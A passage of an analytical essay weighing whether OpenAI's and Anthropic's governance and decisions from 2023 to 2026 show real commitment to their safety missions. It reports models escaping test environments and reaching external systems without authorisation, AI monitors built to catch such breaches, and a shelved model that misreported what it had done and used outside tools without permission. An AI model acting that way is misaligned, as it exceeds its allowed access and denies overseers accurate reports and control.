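Weiss agrees that even well-meaning guardians may yield to whoever supplies the money, computing or knowledge. Weiss adds that a lab can cause harm because its leaders have the wrong motives or because they fail to notice a danger, and that outside guardians help mainly with the first problem. Guardians know less about the technology than the founders do, so they may be worse at spotting what could go wrong. OpenAI's appointment of Christiano partly addresses this. Anthropic's choice of a central banker and a health executive is harder to defend on these grounds, although its trustees only pick directors and don't assess models.

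Weiss argues that profit caps restrain only investors who want profits from their shares. Large technology companies often invest to gain early access to a technology or to sell computing power, and a cap on dividends doesn't limit those benefits. A cap can even backfire, because an investor whose gains are limited has less reason to accept a loss now for a larger reward later, and strict safety standards may be that kind of investment. If Weiss is right, dropping the caps harmed OpenAI's safety mission less than critics of its restructuring feared. But the caps were also meant to send any enormous profits from AGI to the public, and removing them weakened that promise.

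Weiss regards the special legal forms as mostly unnecessary, because directors of an ordinary company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will pay in the long run. This leaves out the case that matters most for a mission, when safety will never pay. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more legal freedom in that case than directors of an ordinary company.

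Finally, Weiss warns that investors and talented staff may avoid companies with unusual structures, so that society loses useful innovation. OpenAI's 2024 fundraising supports this, since investors made a simpler structure a condition of the $6.6 billion they provided. Anthropic's record offering is evidence against it. Buyers paid for shares that gave them almost no say in the company, even though it warned in its filing that it might put its mission ahead of their returns. But Weiss's warning was about start-ups in general, and very few are in enough demand to dictate such terms.

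## Decisions that set safety against money

OpenAI's Foundation can halt a release, and Anthropic's trust can choose most of the board, but these powers matter only if people use them when doing so hurts the company. Between 2023 and 2026, both labs made several decisions in which their safety mission conflicted with money, speed or a customer's wishes.

### Why costly choices are better evidence

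A statement is weak evidence because a company can make it whatever it intends to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a lab is as likely to be committed to its safety mission as not. If 99% of committed labs publish safety principles, and so do 95% of uncommitted ones, then seeing a lab's principles should barely change the observer's mind. The chance that the lab is committed rises from 50% to:

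0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

Suppose the lab delays a profitable product because it did badly on a safety test. If 60% of committed labs would do this, and only 10% of uncommitted ones, the chance that the lab is committed rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. But if the delay also spared the company a lawsuit, perhaps half of uncommitted labs would have done the same, and the chance is only 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

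The size of the sacrifice matters less than whether a company that didn't care about safety would have made the same choice. For each decision, an observer needs to know what the founding mission implied, what keeping to it would cost, what the lab did, and what else could explain it.

Even then, the evidence is skewed in the labs' favor, because companies announce the pauses they make, but outsiders seldom hear about a test a lab skipped or a warning it ignored.

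### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within five days they agreed to take him back.

The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, so they had good reason to remove a chief executive they couldn't trust, however well the business was doing. They accepted some harm to the company when they dismissed him. The likely harm became much greater when most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and the directors reinstated him rather than accept it.

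Safety may not have been the main reason for the dismissal. Former directors testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports. This fits the reason they gave in 2023. Directors of an ordinary company might also dismiss a chief executive for that. The witnesses had lost the dispute and had an interest in defending their decision, and the verdict didn't settle whether they were right.

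Jesse Fried, the Harvard scholar who criticizes mission guardians, told Gioino that the directors had set back their own mission, because Altman is still in charge and they are gone. Fried is comparing the outcome with what the directors hoped for. Altman would also have stayed if they had done nothing, so they did less harm to the mission than Fried suggests. The harm was the loss of safety-minded directors' board seats and any departures of safety staff that the crisis caused.

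The reversal is harder to interpret than the dismissal. The directors may have put the company's survival ahead of its purpose, a case of goal displacement. They may also have reasoned that the same researchers would be more dangerous at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say over them. Either way, the directors responsible for the mission made a costly decision that the rest of the organization refused to carry out.

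### Two pauses in training

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice between July and October 2026. Both pauses followed incidents in which models being tested or trained accessed external computer systems they were not supposed to reach.

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and applied to the newest models intended for release. It covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on August 18.

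OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On August 7 it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to decide what protection a model needs. Given only a general goal, a model at this level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. The policy requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

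OpenAI was therefore partly keeping a promise when it paused. The pause still has some value as evidence, since a company can rewrite its own policy when the policy becomes expensive. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's decision with Anthropic's withdrawal of a similar commitment that February.

The cost of the pause is hard to estimate. Experts cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) thought OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the incident. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or about $15 million every three hours. The delay probably mattered more. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it kept working on products for customers, so it can't have lost much revenue during those two weeks.

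Some of the cost is permanent. OpenAI now uses other AI systems to monitor its models for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. If these systems flag a serious breach and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, staff are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, and a company that only wanted to calm the public could have chosen something cheaper.

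But before the incident, OpenAI had applied this monitoring only to the training it considered riskiest. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, one of the companies whose systems the models had entered. He told Forlini that keeping close track of what AI agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". A lab that had always put safety first would arguably have paid to monitor all of its training sooner.

The delay to Astra was also short. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was at the critical level and described the safeguards it would add for release. Astra was on the market within days. By mid-September, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), the model had helped secure OpenAI's place at the front of the AI race.

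The second pause began after an incident on September 20 and ended on October 1. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted by Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers kept running as usual, and that the company abandoned the training run in which the incident had happened and planned to start a new one. Abandoning a run is a clearer sacrifice than a delay because it wastes the computing power already used.

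A company with no commitment to safety might also have paused after incidents like these. Another breach could have brought lawsuits and strict regulation, and Condon reports that lawmakers and experts were already pressing AI labs to slow down. But the US government was not forcing OpenAI to stop. President Trump said that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI has asked for common rules too. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters in August that labs and countries needed ways to coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI has since said it will argue for international standards on when development should slow or stop. These requests are weaker evidence than the pauses, because a slowdown that binds everyone harms a leading lab far less than one it undertakes alone, and may even protect its lead.

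### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the story first, and CNA published Reuters' account as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it was also more deceptive, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more inclined to push ahead with a task without asking permission, and to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

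OpenAI gave up an October launch and whatever it had spent preparing the model, although some of the work must have carried over. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched in October, customers got their new model two to six weeks late.

The obvious rival explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was a bad product. Businesses don't want to give an AI agent access to their email and accounts if it hides its mistakes and exceeds its instructions. Even a lab with no interest in safety might have held such a model back to protect its reputation.

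Labs seldom drop a release over safety, and Zeff calls OpenAI's shelving of its model a rare case of a major developer doing so. A model that completes more tasks usually finds buyers even if it has faults. The shelving is probably the best evidence that OpenAI's safety mission still affects its decisions. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had set the standard, but OpenAI chose the tests and decided what counted as passing. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's comment that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which doesn't show how far below the bar it fell.

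### From pauses to standing rules

On the day the model's fate became public, OpenAI also published guidelines for *safety cases*. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and the aviation and nuclear industries already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that some structured safety documentation should be required before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which does not commit the company to producing them.

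The rules OpenAI published on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk* are firmer. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before it goes to customers. OpenAI acknowledges the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

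Managers can revise these rules as easily as any other policy, but some of the measures are also built into the company's technical systems. Reconnecting the training systems to the internet would mean rebuilding defenses that several teams depend on, which is the kind of cascade Hannan, Pólos and Carroll described. The review before each release would be easier to weaken, because a hurried review can look the same on paper as a careful one. The rules were weeks old in early December, and no one yet knows what OpenAI will do when they conflict with an important launch.

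### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic made its best-known safety commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, with stricter protections at each higher level. If Anthropic's models reached a level before its protections were ready, the company would stop training bigger models until the protections were in place.

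The promise survived several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a list of the changes, and many of the early ones made the policy looser:

- **October 2024.** Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger protections. It also went from testing its models every three months to every six, or sooner after a large increase in training. It explained that frequent tests had left too little time for thorough ones.
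- **March 2025.** It dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one.
- **May 2025.** It decided that its third-level security standard need not protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. On insiders, it argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that theft by staff would add little to that danger. The reasons may be sound, but the pattern looks like mission drift. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

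The policy also became stricter in places. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and it still promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general promise to stop. The table shows the original wording, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, next to the July 2026 wording.

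| Version | When it applies | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Its models outgrow its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures | The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" |
| July 2026 | It has a highly capable model and a clear lead over competitors | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", for as long as it believes the lead is significant |
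| July 2026 | All competitors with highly capable models can show strong safety measures | It will delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| July 2026 | Any other case | It "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |

The middle two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, and the threshold for that label is far above the old ones. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. It measures that pace partly by effective computing power, which reflects better methods as well as more chips. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean two years' growth in one, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

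The new commitments leave a large gap in the type of race where people worried about AI most want somebody to stop. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model while one rival with poor safety measures is close behind. Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead, and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures, so neither promise to delay applies.

### The argument for dropping the promise

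Anthropic argues that one lab can't make the world safe by pausing alone. If it paused while others went ahead, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic had also expected more help from governments. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

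A small calculation shows when this argument works. Imagine that a careful lab's next model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster if the lab goes straight ahead, and a 1% chance if it first pauses to add protections. The pause may let a careless rival take the lead, in which case the chance of disaster is 10%. If *q* is the chance that the rival takes the lead, the overall risk after a pause is:

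(1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 10%

When *q* is 0.1, the risk is 1.9%, so pausing is safer than going ahead. Pausing becomes the worse choice only when *q* is above 2/9, or about 22%.

A two-week pause gives a rival little chance to catch up, but a two-year pause would almost certainly lose the lead. Anthropic's argument is therefore strong against an open-ended promise to stop but weak against a short pause. The old policy could have required either, depending on how long the protections took to build. Anthropic thinks developers should be able to stop even the best-funded attackers from stealing the most dangerous future models, and building that protection could take a very long time.

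OpenAI's experience is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument. It paused twice in the eight months after Anthropic's rewrite and was still a leading lab at the end of that period. But those pauses lasted only weeks, so they don't show that a lab could survive a long one.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the original approach set out the protections needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. thezvi sees the new policy as "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favor of arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. Anthropic's reasoning also fits goal displacement, because it treats the company's place at the frontier as necessary to the mission.

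The argument may still be right, but a lab with no commitment to safety could make the same one, and it would justify continuing in almost any race.

The change suggests that Anthropic expected the promise to become expensive. It is not evidence that the company went ahead with training it considered too dangerous, because Anthropic gave up the promise before facing the situation the promise described.

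The new policy makes it harder to continue in secret. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and acknowledge serious risks even where rivals pose them too. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve this report. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it as well. This limits Anthropic's use of the argument it gave for dropping its promise, though the board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

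Revisions since February have strengthened some safeguards and weakened another. In April Anthropic added the sentence about considering a pause in other cases, and gave the trust power to ask for an outside review. In July it dropped the requirement to show the full risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It must now show them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with a few sensitive details removed. Anthropic cited its growth, which may be a fair reason for secrecy, but the change leaves fewer people able to object.

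Anthropic's conduct may have been more cautious than its policy. Its models also escaped from test environments in 2026, and the company found three such cases when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. According to 北京商报, it responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing non-essential training. If this single report is right, Anthropic partially paused training within months of dropping its promise to pause.

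### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's clearest refusal came in the same month as the policy rewrite. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, the government told federal agencies to stop using Claude and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic went to court.

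The founding mission didn't clearly require this stand. Anthropic's certificate commits it to developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit but doesn't rule out military work, and the company had been willing to supply the armed forces. The restriction on autonomous weapons is closer to Anthropic's safety mission because it concerns an unreliable system acting without human control, while the restriction on surveillance has more to do with civil liberties.

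Anthropic stood to lose more than one customer. In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion article, the legal scholar Ofer Eldar and the business scholar Mark Ørberg point out that Anthropic's investors and customers include firms involved in defense projects. They warn that a lab that turns down government work risks losing revenue and influence as government demand grows. They put no figure on the loss, and the dispute was still unresolved when they wrote in April. Investors evidently weren't deterred for long, since Anthropic's share offering in November set a record.

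Eldar and Ørberg think the two labs' structures help explain how they responded. OpenAI's profits partly support a charity, so its directors can present a military contract as a way to fund cures for diseases. Anthropic's trust receives no profits, and the company exists mainly to build safe AI, so Anthropic has a harder time describing a controversial contract as serving its mission.

Anthropic could have presented the Pentagon contract as part of its mission, but it chose not to. In February it argued that it had to stay competitive to do safety research. It could have defended the Pentagon's terms in much the same way, by saying that the money would support research and that a less careful lab would otherwise take the contract. The founders' beliefs may explain Anthropic's choice better than its legal form does. OpenAI also negotiated with the Pentagon over safety constraints, so the labs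 differed partly in their terms.

Anthropic's refusal is harder to explain as ordinary business than any other decision by either lab. The company did have some self-interested reasons to refuse. Giving way would have risked angering researchers it couldn't easily replace, and a public stand against surveillance may win over other customers. But those gains were uncertain, and few companies would provoke their own government for them.

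### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most powerful new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of the model's skill at hacking. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable.

The decision fitted the company's mission and cost it about two months of general sales. On June 9 Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a senior product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release. Customers whose harmless requests went to the weaker model got less than they had paid for.

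Sceptics can reasonably reply that calling a model too dangerous to sell is effective advertising. Anthropic's stated reason is still plausible, since OpenAI slowed work on Astra four months later over the same kind of ability.

Anthropic may have used the two months to build safeguards good enough for a wider release, as a careful lab should, or it may have found that it couldn't afford to keep its best technology off the market any longer. Permanently withholding a model while rivals sold similar ones would be much stronger evidence, but neither lab has done that.

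### The decisions compared

Each verdict in the table depends on how easily a company with no commitment to safety might have made the same choice.

| Decision | Cost of putting safety first | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman (November 2023) | The threatened loss of most of the staff | The guardians acted on their duty, though perhaps over honesty more than safety |
| The board takes him back (November 2023) | The likely collapse of the company | The company's survival came before the guardians' judgment |
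| OpenAI pauses training (twice between July and October 2026) | Weeks of delay, an abandoned training run and about 20% more computing for monitored work | Moderate evidence for the mission, since it was also under outside pressure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | A launch two to six weeks late | Fairly strong evidence for the mission, though the model's faults also made it a worse product |
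| OpenAI adopts stricter rules (November 2026) | Slower releases | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic drops its general promise to pause (February 2026) | Nothing yet, but possibly its place at the frontier | Evidence against the mission's hold, with a serious argument behind it |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (February 2026) | Government business of unknown value | Strong evidence of principle, only partly about safety |
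| Anthropic holds back Mythos (April to June 2026) | About two months of general sales | Moderate evidence for the mission, since the restriction was also good publicity |

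## Who stayed, who left and what insiders say

If people carry a lab's founding imprint, its safety mission depends on which early members remain, how much power they have and whom they hire.

### Founders and newcomers

OpenAI's 2015 announcement named 11 founders, and at most three of them appear to remain. *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman is still chief executive and that Greg Brockman, the president, now runs the company day to day. Wojciech Zaremba, a researcher, was still there in 2025. Anthropic has kept all seven of its founders. Its share filing lists them as the initial members of the company that holds their joint vote.

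Anthropic is younger than OpenAI, but it has kept a larger share of its founders than OpenAI had at the same age. In late 2021, when OpenAI was almost six, five of its 11 founders remained. Most of the others had left by the end of 2018, before OpenAI had outside investors or much to sell, so commercial pressure is a poor explanation for those departures.

The number of founders who remain is also a poor measure of their influence. Brockman lost most of his management duties in 2019, according to InternetUA's *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (2026), and took a leave of absence in 2024. OpenAI's infrastructure and product teams now report to him. More than a dozen other leaders have recently left, some for health reasons and others because Altman was cutting side projects to focus on revenue.

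Both labs have hired quickly. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts Anthropic's staff in mid-2026 at roughly 5,000. If that is about right, the company has tripled every year on average since the end of 2023. Even if all 300 people from 2023 had stayed, they would make up only 6% of the staff, so at least 94% would have joined after Anthropic first promised to stop training if its protections fell behind.

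Under the assumptions of the earlier dilution example, a company that triples in size and loses 10% of its staff each year closes 70% of the gap between veterans and recruits annually. Anthropic's culture must therefore depend almost entirely on whom it hires and how its founders use their authority.

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI. These figures are consistent with people staying at Anthropic because of its purpose, but there are other explanations. OpenAI had more engineers to lose and Anthropic was growing faster, so more engineers would have moved to Anthropic than left it for OpenAI even if nobody cared about safety. Anthropic's shares were also rising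 steeply in value, which gave people a financial reason to join or stay.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Before co-founding Anthropic, Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and Daniela Amodei was its vice president of safety and policy, according to Contrary Research. Contrary Research counts eight co-founders because it includes Ben Mann, another former OpenAI employee.

Dario Amodei has described the split as a disagreement over vision and trust. In interviews he has said that his group at OpenAI believed models would keep improving with more computing power, and that developers also had to work out how to make them safe. He denied leaving over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He thought it more productive to start a company with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

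The founders gave these accounts after Anthropic had become a rival. OpenAI gave a milder account when it announced Amodei's departure in December 2020, writing that he and some colleagues were planning a project that would probably do less product development and more research. The lower emphasis on products didn't last, and Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

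Anthropic's founders took OpenAI's technical strategy with them. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led OpenAI's research on how predictably language models improve with size, and Tom Brown was the lead author of its paper on GPT-3, the model behind its first commercial service. Like OpenAI, Anthropic built ever larger models, sold access to them and raised money from cloud computing companies. It differed mainly in its legal structure and in the priority it claimed to give safety. Studies of founders who leave one firm to start another would lead us to expect this combination of one deliberate reversal and a great deal of copying.

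Anthropic's founders may, however, have acquired their concern for safety outside OpenAI. In 2016, while at Google, Dario Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on how AI systems could cause accidental harm. Of his five co-authors, Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic, John Schulman was already a founder of OpenAI, and Paul Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both companies may therefore have drawn their safety mission from a small community of researchers who have moved between labs.

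It is hard to say whether the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI saved the mission or split it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a declining organization can complain or leave, and that when leaving is easy, the people most likely to complain are often the first to go. OpenAI lost its two most senior executives responsible for research and safety in this way. Anthropic then made it easier for later dissenters to leave, which perhaps gave OpenAI a reason to offer better treatment to those it wanted to keep.

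But OpenAI kept working on safety after 2020, making some of its largest safety commitments and deciding to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The split also created another competitor. In 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited heightened competition, some of which it had created. Google and others would probably have competed just as hard without Anthropic, so its founders aren't solely to blame for the pressure they now describe.

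### The companies of Sutskever and Murati

Two more of OpenAI's leaders founded labs after living through the 2023 crisis. Ilya Sutskever was one of the directors who dismissed Altman, though he soon said he regretted it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, briefly replaced Altman as chief executive. Neither gave their new company mission guardians.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that it would build nothing else before a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that this would shield it from short-term commercial pressure. Having no customers provides that protection, but the company still needs investors, who had put in about $3 billion by spring 2025 and will presumably want a return. Gross left for Meta in mid-2025.

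Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, founded in early 2025, is a public benefit corporation. According to news reports from that year, Murati can outvote the rest of the board. In January 2026 two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI.

Sutskever and Murati may have concluded from the events of 2023 that a board with legal power but no staff support is useless. They may also have found that investors wouldn't accept guardians, or simply have wanted to be in charge. People who left OpenAI kept its faith in large models more reliably than its idea of guardians. All three companies rely heavily on their founders, but only Anthropic added guardians.

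### What became of OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly set up teams to work on the long-term dangers of AI and later broken them up.

| Team | Task | Dates | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI much more capable than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Until October 2024 | Other teams |
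| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission to staff and the public | September 2024 to February 2026 | Other teams; its leader became chief futurist |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | October 2023 to July 2026 (OpenAI disputes the end date) | Separate leaders for each type of risk |

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023 and gave the team four years to solve its problem, but the team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic to do similar work.

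John Schulman, who took over alignment research at OpenAI, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and stayed only about six months before joining Murati. He too wanted to concentrate on alignment, but he wrote that he wasn't leaving OpenAI for lack of support, since its leaders had backed the work. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, left that October to work more independently. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. Neither he nor Schulman accused the company of neglecting safety, as Leike had.

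In the latest changes, in July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had made a similar change less than two years before. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke, at first temporarily.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), saying that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two sides agree on much of the new arrangement but disagree about whether it still amounts to a team. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together.

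*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard from campaigners who want stricter oversight of the company, makes the record look somewhat worse than it is. It states that OpenAI has dissolved four safety groups since its restructuring in October 2025, but its own longer account implies that two of them had gone a year or more before that. The scorecard places the end of the Preparedness team just before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, while Constantin places it weeks afterwards. If Constantin is right, OpenAI had already seen what could go wrong when it closed the team.

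The work evidently continued. OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability roughly a week after Preparedness reportedly ended, and in September it shelved a model because of tests that Jain's staff oversaw. Levitt and March would expect routines to outlast a team.

Frequent reorganization still has a drawback, because specialists spread across a company have to object to a release one at a time, whereas a team with its own leader and budget can object as a group. The most successful of the French job-training enterprises likewise kept social workers and production staff in separate groups that met regularly. Glaese's combined post brings safety and research staff closer together but also lets one executive settle their disputes privately.

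### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers published a letter on October 8, and OpenAI answered the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts.

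OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

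In the letter, the researchers also warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to three oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

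The two accounts could both be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule about confidential information while trying to help an outside investigator, and OpenAI could have enforced that rule more strictly because the investigation was embarrassing. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect its secrets, and the researchers have a personal interest in clearing their names. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without knowing what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI usually dismisses people for the same offense.

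Whoever is right, an employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an outside evaluator has a reason to tell the next evaluator less. OpenAI could make staff less afraid to talk by publishing clear rules on what they may share, or by letting the committee review the case.

### Critics inside Anthropic

Anthropic has had fewer public critics among its staff, but it has had some. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. Sharma wrote that it had repeatedly proved hard to let values govern actions, and that people in the organization faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular breach, and it described the same failing in Sharma and in society at large. Still, it came from the head of a safety team, two weeks before Anthropic dropped its general promise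 to pause.

In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although he disliked the thought of enriching dictators. He said it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Amodei was defending a compromise, so he had no reason to exaggerate how uncomfortable it was.

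### Why public criticism is a poor measure

The difference in the number of public critics may not reflect how many people at each lab are unhappy, because people who leave one lab may be more likely to speak out than people who leave the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each employ 1,000 people, and that 100 at the first and 300 at the second think their company has abandoned its mission. At each lab, 30% of these people leave. A third of those who leave the first lab speak out, so it has 10 public critics. Only one in 18 of those who leave the second lab does, so it has five, even though it had three times as many disillusioned employees.

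Contracts can affect how much former employees of each lab criticize it in public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former staff from the promise. Two months later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them. Silence from people who left either lab before mid-2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they were content.

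Current staff also have a financial reason to stay quiet. In February 2026 Anthropic offered to let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, according to Sacra. Split evenly among 5,000 people, that would be at least $1 million each, though early employees surely held most of the shares. The offer valued the company at about $350 billion. By early June, a new funding round had raised the valuation to $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. OpenAI arranged its own $7 billion share sale that summer, according to *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up* (Hunt, 2026).

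Owning shares biases what people say in the company's favor, but former employees who quit in protest, lost an internal argument or joined a competitor have reasons to describe it harshly. Leike was hardly a neutral judge after he moved to Anthropic, though the move doesn't make his criticism false.

Testimony is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, refused to promise not to criticize the company. He expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Schulman's defense of OpenAI's leaders also deserves some weight, because he gave it as he left to join Anthropic, their main rival.

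## Outside comparisons and rival explanations

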